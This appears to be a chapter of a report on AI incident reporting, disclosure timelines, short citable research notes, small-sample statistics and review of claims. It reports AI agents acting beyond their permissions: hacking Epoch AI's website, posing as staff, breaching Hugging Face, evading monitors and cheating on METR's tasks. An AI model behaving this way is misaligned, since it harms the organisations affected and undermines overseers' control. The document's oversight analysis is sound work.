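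GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent* dates the first event to 20 October. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and set up a "hotline" where agents could write to a person. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, sometimes posing as real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy service. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Epoch then let the test continue on a local copy of its site. The agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real site twice. Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November, and both organisations published their accounts on 13 November.

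Epoch AI and Trajectory could each describe what the other could not see. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* lists three events and confirms that the agents accessed no private data, which only the site's owner could establish. Trajectory knew what it had told the agents to do, and it admitted that nobody had properly taken over oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch could not have discovered this from its server logs. Trajectory also identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch did not independently verify.

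Press accounts of the case differ on the number of agents. GeekWeek reports about 40 for the first event, while Punto Informatico reports 80, perhaps for the whole test. A short table listing the number of agents in each event would have prevented the confusion.

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that run such tests: informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. The monitoring standard follows from the gap during the manager's leave, and in practice means that every test needs a named deputy who can stop it. Consent would have spared Epoch the first surprise but not the later ones, since the agents returned to the real site even after Epoch had agreed to a test on a copy. Testers also cannot ask permission from every website an agent might visit, so they need to combine consent with a test environment that has no route to the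 live internet. Full reporting needs a definition too, and the seven parts listed earlier would be a reasonable start.

### How long each step took

Hoefer argues that the false tip to the Philadelphia police involved at least three separate delays. The ones worth measuring are the time until the event is detected, until the people affected are notified, and until a report is published. The table counts every delay from the day of the event.

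| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, by OpenAI (10 days) |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September (84 days) | Unclear |
| Tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |
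| Epoch AI website | 20 October | Unclear; Epoch noticed during the event | Epoch already knew | 13 November (24 days) |

The dates for Hugging Face are the most reliable, since they come from OpenAI's own report and fit Hugging Face's timeline. The dates for Philadelphia come from press accounts that agree with each other. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but the actual delay was longer, and most of it came before Anthropic found the tip.

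Nobody can divide the Medicare delay in this way. An OpenAI model in training was supposed to research public medical information but got into a portal for Medicare and pharmaceutical statistics. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* gives both dates in the table and attributes the September one to Australian officials. The officials stressed that the portal holds no individual medical records, though the agent reached some files that were not public. OpenAI may have discovered the access only in September, which would be a failure of monitoring, or it may have known for weeks before telling anyone, which would be a failure of candour. A published detection date would show which it was.

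"Developer noticed" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the first alert or to the point when someone understood it. The table gives eight days for Hugging Face because an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the breach. But OpenAI had already received an alert within a day of 26 June, when agents first took control of the internal software store. Its staff saw the activity but did not recognise what it could lead to. A report should therefore give both the date of the first alert and the date when someone understood it.

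Victims can lose evidence if they learn of a breach late. The security executive writing in TechRadar says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation with that policy that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days left to save its logs from the day of the breach.

The two fastest disclosures in the table involved organisations that caught the agents themselves. UK AISI also noticed the behaviour in its own test quickly, on 28 July, three days after it began, according to Constellation Research. Four cases are too few to support statistical conclusions, and they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet.

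### The value of a second account

The Hugging Face and Epoch cases suggest that the most useful second account comes from someone with different evidence. Hugging Face could show what the agents did inside its systems, and OpenAI could show where the agents came from. The companies connected their investigations through the matching credentials, which neither could have done alone.

A second author adds less when working from the same evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied on data from OpenAI, so they could correct its interpretation but would have struggled to notice if the data left out a server. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security firm describes 510 files that it retrieved from two public repositories where the agents had stored their work. The files cover less than nine hours of the attack, but the firm did not need either company to provide them.

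Outsiders have also found events that the developer's account missed or played down. OpenAI had reported that on 13 May an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. An independent researcher later found signs that agents had compromised two user accounts and probed Hugging Face's servers that month, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described, though none found proof of a breach in May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about the rest.

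Neely thinks an AI company's report of an incident can be better when the company expects the affected organisation to publish its own, and that Trajectory was frank partly because it knew Epoch would publish. This is plausible, but it works only when the affected organisation notices the agents and can find out whose they are. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no reason to connect a message in their spam filter with an AI company.

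### Reports as public relations

Companies can protect their reputation by leaving embarrassing incidents out of voluntary reports. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got around monitors or guardrails. Most of these cases are not public. OpenAI had by then disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour in a September announcement. Many of the undisclosed cases may be trivial, since the companies set up tests to provoke this behaviour and none is known to have done tangible harm. But outsiders cannot tell whether the six were typical, the most serious or the easiest to explain.

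Other events came to light because outsiders looked for them. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a web security service. They found three attempted hacks of public data providers and agent activity going back to at least 6 March, some of which they linked to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, according to a statement quoted by Willison. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had disclosed them.

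The objection is much weaker for what the reports disclosed. OpenAI did not have to reveal that its staff had let a test continue after an alert, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it. Trajectory's admission about the manager's leave was similar. Both companies may have calculated that candour would look better than a later leak, but the admissions are no less useful for that.

Companies still choose their words carefully. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Straits Times carried an account that used "should have" instead, which is closer to an admission of fault. Because of such changes, it is safer to quote these reports from the original.

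The reports published so far are fairly good evidence about the events they cover but very poor evidence about how many others there were. A developer could partly fix this with little effort by publishing, with each report, the number of events under review and its rule for choosing which to describe. Outsiders would need access to the full list to check that the developer had followed the rule. GovAI would go further and require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near-miss, which would take that choice away from the developer.

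## Short citable reports of preliminary and partial results

Rapid incident reports describe single events, so they are poorly suited to partial results. Medicine and biology publish small or early findings in short reports that scientists can cite like any other publication.

### Short reports in medicine and biology

A medical *case report* describes one patient or a few, usually because something about the illness or treatment was unusual. The CARE guidelines, available since 2013, give authors a 13-item checklist that covers, among other things, the timeline, diagnostic tests, treatment, outcome and patient consent. The title should include the words "case report" so that readers don't mistake one patient's recovery for a trial result.

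The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes *Notes from the Field* in its weekly bulletin. Each note is about a page long and covers a recent or continuing event, such as an outbreak. Authors may include unconfirmed information and do not have to reach a conclusion. Before this format existed, the bulletin published a short report in June 1981 on five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia, the first published account of what doctors later called AIDS. Five cases were too few to show how common the disease was or what caused it, but the report allowed doctors elsewhere to recognise it.

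*Eurosurveillance*, the journal of the EU's disease control agency, publishes *rapid communications*, short papers on urgent findings that reviewers check within days. On 31 March 2022 Public Health Scotland heard about five small children with severe hepatitis that the usual viruses did not explain. It found eight more cases and published a rapid communication on 14 April, while new cases were still appearing. Five of the children had tested positive for an adenovirus, which the paper presented as a useful but incomplete clue. Studies published the following year pointed to a second virus, which usually needs an adenovirus or something similar to multiply.

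Biologists also have *micropublications*, peer-reviewed articles that report a single result, often with one figure. The journal *microPublication Biology* accepts repeats of earlier experiments and negative results, such as a finding that removing a gene from a worm has no effect.

Scientists can cite all of these because each has named authors, a date, a label for the type of report and usually a DOI, a link that still works if the publisher moves the article. The publisher also links any correction to the original. None of this depends on length, so a one-page note on an AI model could have all of it.

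### What AI safety researchers use instead

AI safety researchers publish partial results in several formats, most designed for other purposes. One is the *system card*, the document a developer releases with a new model to describe the tests run on it.

| Format | Lasting reference | Old versions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notes and updates | Usually just a web address | Up to the laboratory | The laboratory can edit or delete them |
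| Evaluators' posts | Usually just a web address | Up to the evaluator | The developer may have to approve the text |
| System cards | Usually just a web address | Up to the developer | One finding is hard to locate among many |
| Workshop papers | Usually a page on a review site | Often kept | Fixed deadlines; often no formal publication |
| Preprints | DOI | Kept | Moderators may refuse very slight papers |
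| Repository deposits | DOI | Kept | Few people will come across them |

Some laboratories already label their notes well. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, publishes short updates between papers and asks readers to treat them like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI systems do what people intend, says that workshops have poor quality filters and cost a lot to attend, while forum posts appear quickly but rarely get a close reading from experts unless they are very popular. The journal is setting up an alternative to these informal formats, so it has a reason to stress their faults, but the criticism seems fair.

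A laboratory or evaluator could keep publishing reports on its own website to reach readers, and make them lastingly citable by depositing the same text in Zenodo, a free repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN. The deposit would preserve the original text. Zenodo assigns a DOI to each version and another that always leads to the latest one.

arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, also keeps every version and assigns DOIs. Its moderators do not referee papers, but they can turn away submissions that they think lack original or substantive research, and a page about ten runs might strike them that way. In October 2025 its computer science section also stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. A note with new data is neither of these, although moderators could take an incident report for a position paper if half of it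 consisted of policy recommendations. First-time authors generally need an endorsement from someone who has already published on arXiv, and since January 2026 a university email address has not been enough on its own. A customer who discovers a flaw probably won't know anyone who could endorse them.

### Journals and conferences

No AI safety journal appears to have a category for incident reports or short partial results. The Alignment Journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors say they want more negative results, by which they mean impossibility proofs, refutations of published work, attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason, and the like. They reject evaluations without sending them for review unless the work also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance, and they want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular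 model, dataset, or benchmark". A finding that one model did something in three of ten attempts could hardly meet that test.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, announced *ACM AI Letters*, a journal of short papers with rapid peer review, in *Highly Anticipated AI Journal Now Accepting Submissions* (2025). The journal welcomes late-breaking results and accounts of practical applications of AI, and ACM waives publication charges for the first three years. The listed topics don't include incident reports, so an author would need to ask the editors whether one would qualify as a practical application.

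IAAI, a conference on applied AI, has come closest to accepting incident analyses in their own right. *Submit Your AI Incident Research to IAAI!* (Paeth, 2024) invited papers of four to six pages and two-page posters for the 2025 meeting. Reviewers were to judge whether a paper would help people deploy AI safely, and the AI Incident Database would attach each accepted paper to the incidents it discussed. For the 2026 meeting, AAAI, the association that runs the conference, listed the analysis of failures and incidents under a broader heading, "Tools and Methodologies".

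Conferences are still too slow for a warning. AAAI's timetable for its 2027 meeting set a submission deadline of 8 September 2026, decisions on 30 October and presentations in the second half of February, more than five months after the deadline.

### What a partial result should contain

A one-page note can be worth citing if it includes six things:

- *Model version*: the exact version tested, because developers often keep training a model under the same name.
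- *Number of runs*: how many attempts there were and how many showed the behaviour. "30%" could mean 3 in 10 or 300 in 1,000.
- *Elicitation effort*: how hard the team tried to bring the behaviour out, including its prompts, tools and computing budget, and whether any safeguards were off.
- *Stopping reason*: why the team ended the test when it did.
- *Exclusions*: which runs the team left out of the figures, and why.
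- *Unsupported claim*: the conclusion that readers are most likely to draw wrongly.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that a good public post can already come close to a short citable report. The institute tested whether Anthropic's model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

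| Item | What the post contains |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026; no more exact version |
| Number of runs | 10, of which 3 succeeded; 22 of 32 steps completed on average |
| Elicitation effort | The model had instructions to attack, access to the network and up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) per run |
| Stopping reason | A token limit for each run; no reason for choosing ten runs |
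| Exclusions | None mentioned |
| Unsupported claim | That the model could attack a well-defended system |

The exact version matters because UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's training), which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Someone citing only "Mythos Preview" could accurately report either this result or the earlier one.

Elicitation effort matters most when a model fails. The model's performance in the simulation was still improving at the token limit, so 3 in 10 may understate what it could do with a higher limit. A team with weak tools or poor prompts may also miss a capability that another team could elicit in an afternoon.

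Evaluators can unintentionally distort a result by letting what they observe determine when they stop. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, and an evaluator stops as soon as it appears. It has about a 40% chance of appearing within the first ten runs, in which case the evaluator would report a rate of at least one in ten, at least double the true rate. An evaluator who planned all ten runs in advance would also sometimes get a high figure, but would be right on average.

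The same post has a good example of an unsupported claim. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. UK AISI warned readers not to conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

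### Intervals for small samples

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten more attempts could easily produce one success or five. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If evaluators calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their test.

The formula in most introductory textbooks works badly with so few runs. For 0 successes in 10 it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if ten failures proved that success was impossible. The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids this. If a proportion *p* of *n* runs succeeded, the two ends of the interval are

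(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The middle of the interval is then 0.492 ÷ 1.384, or 0.356, and each end is 0.343 ÷ 1.384, or 0.248, away from it. The interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so the model might succeed in one attempt out of nine or in more than half.

The formula can also be applied to UK AISI's own incident in July 2026, when agents acted outside their limits in 10 of 122 runs. The 122 runs covered seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only these two models acted outside their limits. Sol did so in one run, so Mythos 5 did so in the other nine.

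| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes the attack simulation, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Newer checkpoint completes it, 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Agents act outside their limits, all models, 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5–14.4% |
| The same, Mythos 5 only, 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only, 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% |

The overall figure of 8% therefore describes both models poorly. It depends heavily on how many runs each model got, and would have been higher if the institute had used Mythos 5 more often. A research note should give separate counts for each model whenever they are available.

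The intervals for the two Mythos Preview results overlap a great deal, even though the newer checkpoint succeeded 6 times and the older one 3. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of at least three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the difference in successes is weak evidence of that. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many runs.

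These calculations assume the runs are independent, and in UK AISI's incident some were not. Later agents found and reused accounts and other material that one agent had left online, so misconduct in one run made it easier in another. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 4–18%.

### When nothing happens

If a behaviour never appears in a test, the *rule of three* divides three by the number of runs to give an approximate upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence. The limit is about 3% for 100 runs and about 1% for 300.

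The rule follows from the chance that all *n* runs are clean, which is (1 − *p*) to the power *n* if the true rate is *p*. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. The shortcut is a little too high for very few runs. For ten runs, it gives 30% rather than the 26% calculated earlier.

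The other five models in UK AISI's test stayed within their limits in all 44 of their combined runs. The rule gives an upper bound of about 7% for the five as a group. But if each had about nine runs, any one of them could have a true rate as high as 28% and still plausibly stay within its limits every time. The test is therefore weak evidence that these five models are safe.

A model can pass many tests and still have a serious problem. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator who does 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Once the public uses that model for a million similar tasks, it will misbehave about 1,000 times.

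Clean results are worth publishing even when they seem too small to matter, because they can be combined. If three teams each run the same test 100 times on the same version of a model and see no failures, their combined 300 runs lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 3% to 1%. The combined figure is only right if teams publish whatever they find. If a fourth team sees two failures and doesn't report them, the limit will be too low.

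### Tests designed to provoke failure

Even a precise rate from a test may be a bad guide to how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Evaluators often choose conditions in which a failure is likely, because they want to see what the model could do. In July UK AISI had given its agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other contexts.

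The rate in ordinary use depends on how often each kind of situation comes up and how often the model fails in it. Suppose that agents misbehave in 8% of tasks that resemble the test and never in other tasks. The overall rate would be 8 in a million if one task in 10,000 resembled the test, and 800 in a million if one in 100 did. The test measures the 8%, but not how common such tasks are or how often agents misbehave in other tasks, and a confidence interval around the 8% doesn't account for either.

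Selecting the worst prompt also distorts the results. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 prompts ten times each, and the true failure rate is 10% for all of them. There is about a 95% chance that at least one prompt will produce three or more failures. If the evaluator reports only that prompt, the model will seem at least three times as likely to fail as it is. The evaluator can correct this by running the chosen prompt again and reporting the new runs separately, along with the number of prompts tried.

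Tests that provoke failure are worth publishing. One failure is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and a developer can repeat the test to check whether a fix worked. Any failure rate in the report should be labelled as measured under test conditions.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the largest uncertainty comes from a decision about scoring, which an ordinary confidence interval leaves out. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had this problem when it measured the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

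METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. Its estimate varied greatly depending on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
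| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the top row excludes the other two estimates. Someone who saw only that row could reasonably think the true figure was almost certainly under 40 hours. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were in the test and how each attempt went, but not for the choice of scoring rule.

None of the three treatments is clearly correct. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which were the most informative ones for a model this capable, so the interval for this option extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR's *Task-Completion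 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page, also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

METR published all three numbers even though it considered none of them robust. This was better than choosing one or waiting for a perfect test, because other evaluators now know that cheating can make this kind of measurement almost meaningless. METR also put all three in the same paragraph of its summary, which makes journalists less likely to quote just one. In an earlier report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave the range of 75 to 350 minutes before its best estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which is another simple way to discourage people from quoting a single number.

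METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, and the time-horizon test adds little support. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR discloses this at the top and says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

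Readers can misunderstand even a solid estimate. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) complained that people often overstate the precision of time horizons. It also corrected the common belief that a time horizon is how long an AI system can work on its own. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, and an AI system often finishes them several times faster.

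### Correcting published figures

Short reports will contain mistakes, and METR's time horizons show how an organisation can correct them in public. To calculate a time horizon, METR gives a model about 230 tasks of known or estimated length and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) explained in a March research note that its calculation had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the available tasks, so their curves cross 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, where a flatter curve crosses later. METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March, and the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

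After finding that mistake, METR also checked which other reasonable choices would have changed the results, and included this in the note. It used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main example because that model was closest to the limit of the test.

| Change to the analysis | Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
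| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Crediting Opus 4.6 with more successes lowers its score because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the curve flatter. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for short tasks and then fall steeply, so it crosses 50% sooner. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave results within its published intervals, which were already very wide. But a reader who saw only the headline figure of about 12 hours would have been surprised by how many defensible choices gave 7 or 9.

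Other evaluators could copy several features of METR's results page. METR lists changes by date, including the correction of 3 March, names some recent models for which it has no result, and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. That is sensible for a table of results, but it would leave out measurements that failed in an interesting way, so separate posts like the one on GPT-5.6 Sol are useful.

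On 29 January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, an update to its original method, Time Horizon 1.0. The new version had 34% more tasks, and more than twice as many tasks that take a person at least eight hours. METR (2026) reported that this made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the main estimate to 2.3 times. However, human testers had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate the lengths of the other 26.

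The corrected figures from March are still called Time Horizon 1.1, so anyone who cited a recent model's "Time Horizon 1.1" result in February may have used a number up to 25% higher than the one now under that name at the same address. Software developers avoid this by giving even small fixes their own version number, such as 1.1.1. Each version of a published result should also have its own DOI, and the new version should list the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. Until evaluators do this, anyone citing their results should include the date they read them.

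## Review before and after release

General medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish an article after submission, according to research cited in *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*. But peer review combines several jobs, and different people could do most of them separately in much less time.

### Five checks

Suppose an outside evaluator writes in a draft report that a developer's agent logged in to a supplier's server with a password it had found. Five checks could each catch a different mistake in the draft.

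| Check | Who does it | Likely time | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness at intake | An editor or analyst | Minutes to five working days | The draft omits the model version |
| Factual check by affected parties | The supplier and the developer | Two days to a week | The server held test data, not customer records |
| Technical check against logs | Someone independent who can see the logs | Days to weeks | The agent logged in three times, not once |
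| Screening for dangerous detail | A security specialist | Hours, or longer if a fix is pending | The password still works |
| Correction after release | Readers, the author and anyone with new evidence | No fixed end | A second supplier finds the same agent in its records |

The times are estimates, though some have precedents. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report within five working days, and METR gave companies a week's notice of one of its reports. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices over about two and a half weeks.

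Checking that a form is complete takes little effort, but a complete form can still be wrong. The supplier knows what was on its server and the developer knows which model was running, so both should correct factual errors. Because they also care how the report makes them look, they should leave the conclusions to the author.

Screening should be the last step before release because the other checks tend to add detail. Even an accurate report could help an attacker if it described an unfixed vulnerability. The federal guidance of October 2026 advises that, before restarting an agent, operators patch or report any vulnerability it exploited, so a screener can ask whether the operator has done so.

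A screener can often paraphrase a passage instead of deleting it. Wijk and colleagues could quote only thirty extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property. They paraphrased others in curly brackets. The same method would work for dangerous passages, and readers could see where the wording had changed.

### How database editors decide

The AI Incident Database has the longest experience of checking AI incident reports from outside companies. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), some of whom edit the database, describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* how its editors handled more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports.

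The editors first decide whether an event belongs. Near-misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, do belong. Harm that has not yet occurred or been discovered goes into a separate category called "issues", which the editors planned to align with the OECD's "hazards".

Editors then decide whether a new report describes an event they already have. According to the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), incidents at first had numbers but no titles, because descriptions change as people learn more and the participants would have struggled to agree on wording. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that searches for existing incidents similar to a new report. Editors would still decide whether any of them match the report, but they would have fewer records to compare.

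The editors proposed the term *variant* for an incident that has the same causes as a known one, involves the same AI system and does similar harm. For example, a translation program might give thousands of people the same sexist translation. Identifying variants requires details that reports often lack. Some coverage of Tesla crashes groups many accidents together without enough technical information to separate them.

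In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and some of their children went into foster care. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use or when the harm ended. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, though each family's case could reasonably count as a separate incident.

Whether a piece of disinformation gets its own incident number can depend on press coverage. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own number because there was enough reporting on it alone. Other fakes appear only within entries on whole campaigns, so the incident count partly reflects whether journalists covered fakes separately or together.

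The editors also accept reports of harm to society when they cannot identify an individual victim. In one entry, YouTube reportedly recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Entries like this are the hardest to compare with others.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missing fact. Some are unavailable to the editors but known to somebody, such as the exact model a company used. Others are unattainable, for example because the logs no longer exist. It may also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. A legal duty to report would help mainly with the unavailable facts.

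The core editing method did not explicitly address this uncertainty, but the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme did, with its "known" and "potential" labels. Annotators also saved the passage they relied on and their reasons, so that a later expert could upgrade or downgrade a label. But in 2024 only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, had been classified under this scheme. The main record should include such labels too, since many readers will never open the classifications.

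Clearer rules reduce disagreement between editors but don't eliminate it. The team behind another of the database's schemes, on types of harm, found this when it repeatedly revised its definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues give no figure for how often annotators disagreed. A database could easily give two editors the same fifty reports and publish how often their decisions matched.

### The cost of publishing before peer review

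Biomedical preprints offer some evidence on what is lost when findings appear before peer review, because readers can compare a preprint with the journal article that followed. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv with the versions journals had published by 30 April 2020. Four annotators looked for meaningful changes between the abstracts of the first posted version and the article, and graded how much each change affected the main conclusions.

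| Change to the abstract | COVID-19 papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 21 (24%) | 35 (36%) |
| Main conclusion slightly altered, strengthened or softened | 51 (59%) | 55 (57%) |
| Major change to a main conclusion | 15 (17%) | 7 (7%) |

Only one of the 184 articles contradicted its preprint. Major changes were probably more common in the COVID-19 papers, but the samples are small. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 11–27% for those papers and 4–14% for the others.

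These figures may make preprints look more reliable than they are. Only 3–4% of the preprints posted in the period had reached a journal by the cut-off date, and papers that journals rejected or took longer to accept may have had more serious problems. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* is less open to this objection, because 119 of its 152 preprints had reached a journal. The preprint and journal versions differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 55% of those 119 cases, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

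Neither comparison isolates the effect of peer review. Brierley and colleagues point out that authors may have revised their papers because of comments from colleagues, or added new data on their own initiative. Some had responded to a journal's reviewers before posting the preprint.

The evidence applies best to research notes, which are like small scientific studies. It suggests that details change much more often than conclusions, so an early note can be useful if readers treat its exact figures as provisional.

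The evidence from preprints applies less well to incident reports. A scientist usually posts a preprint after finishing the study, whereas an incident investigator may publish while evidence is still arriving. The author of an incident report may also work for the company at fault. Preprint authors usually expect journal reviewers to read their work, which gives them an incentive for care that many incident reporters lack. The rate of major corrections could therefore be well above 17%, especially for claims about causes, but nobody appears to have measured it.

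### Checking claims against logs

The technical check is the hardest to arrange because the company under review usually holds the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review those investigations. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data AI developers must preserve, since reviewers cannot check logs that no longer exist.

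Reviewing safety tests takes fewer resources than repeating them. OpenAI relied on outside review when it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It had tested whether someone could retrain the models to be highly dangerous in fields such as biology or hacking. The tests needed a lot of computing, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results rather than rerun the tests. The assessors received records of the test runs and recommended improvements over several weeks. This kind of review can find a badly designed test, but it would probably miss one that the company had left out of the records.

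Incident reviewers often cannot recreate the event, so they usually have to rely on records. The federal guidance therefore asks organisations to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that include rejected actions. According to the National Law Review, it also advises them to have humans verify key facts and to cross-check those facts using models from a different family than the one that caused the incident.

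A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first model misses 10% of the false statements in a summary of the logs. A second model that independently misses 10% would leave 1% undetected. If it misses half of the statements the first model missed, 5% would go undetected. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

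Human checks can be selective too. A person should verify every fact that the main conclusions depend on, then check a random sample of the rest. If sixty randomly chosen statements contain no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate among the rest below about 5%.

This advice would have been awkward to follow in the Hugging Face investigation, where the outsiders analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. A company that limits quotations from its agents' reasoning may refuse to send more than a thousand full transcripts to a rival's model. One solution is to keep the transcripts in-house by running another developer's open-weight model on the company's own computers, though that model may be weaker.

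The guidance also tells operators to assume that an agent's output may contain attacks on the systems that monitor it. Reviewers should take the same precaution, because a transcript could include text that misleads the model reading it. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent can't reach. In the stolen-password example, the supplier's server log would be much better evidence of three logins than the agent's transcript.

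### The right to correct and the right to veto

A company with a *right to correct* can show an author that a statement is false, but the author decides what to change. A *veto* lets the company block a statement even if it is true. The difference matters most in practice when the company doesn't reply, because the author can then publish anyway unless the company has a veto.

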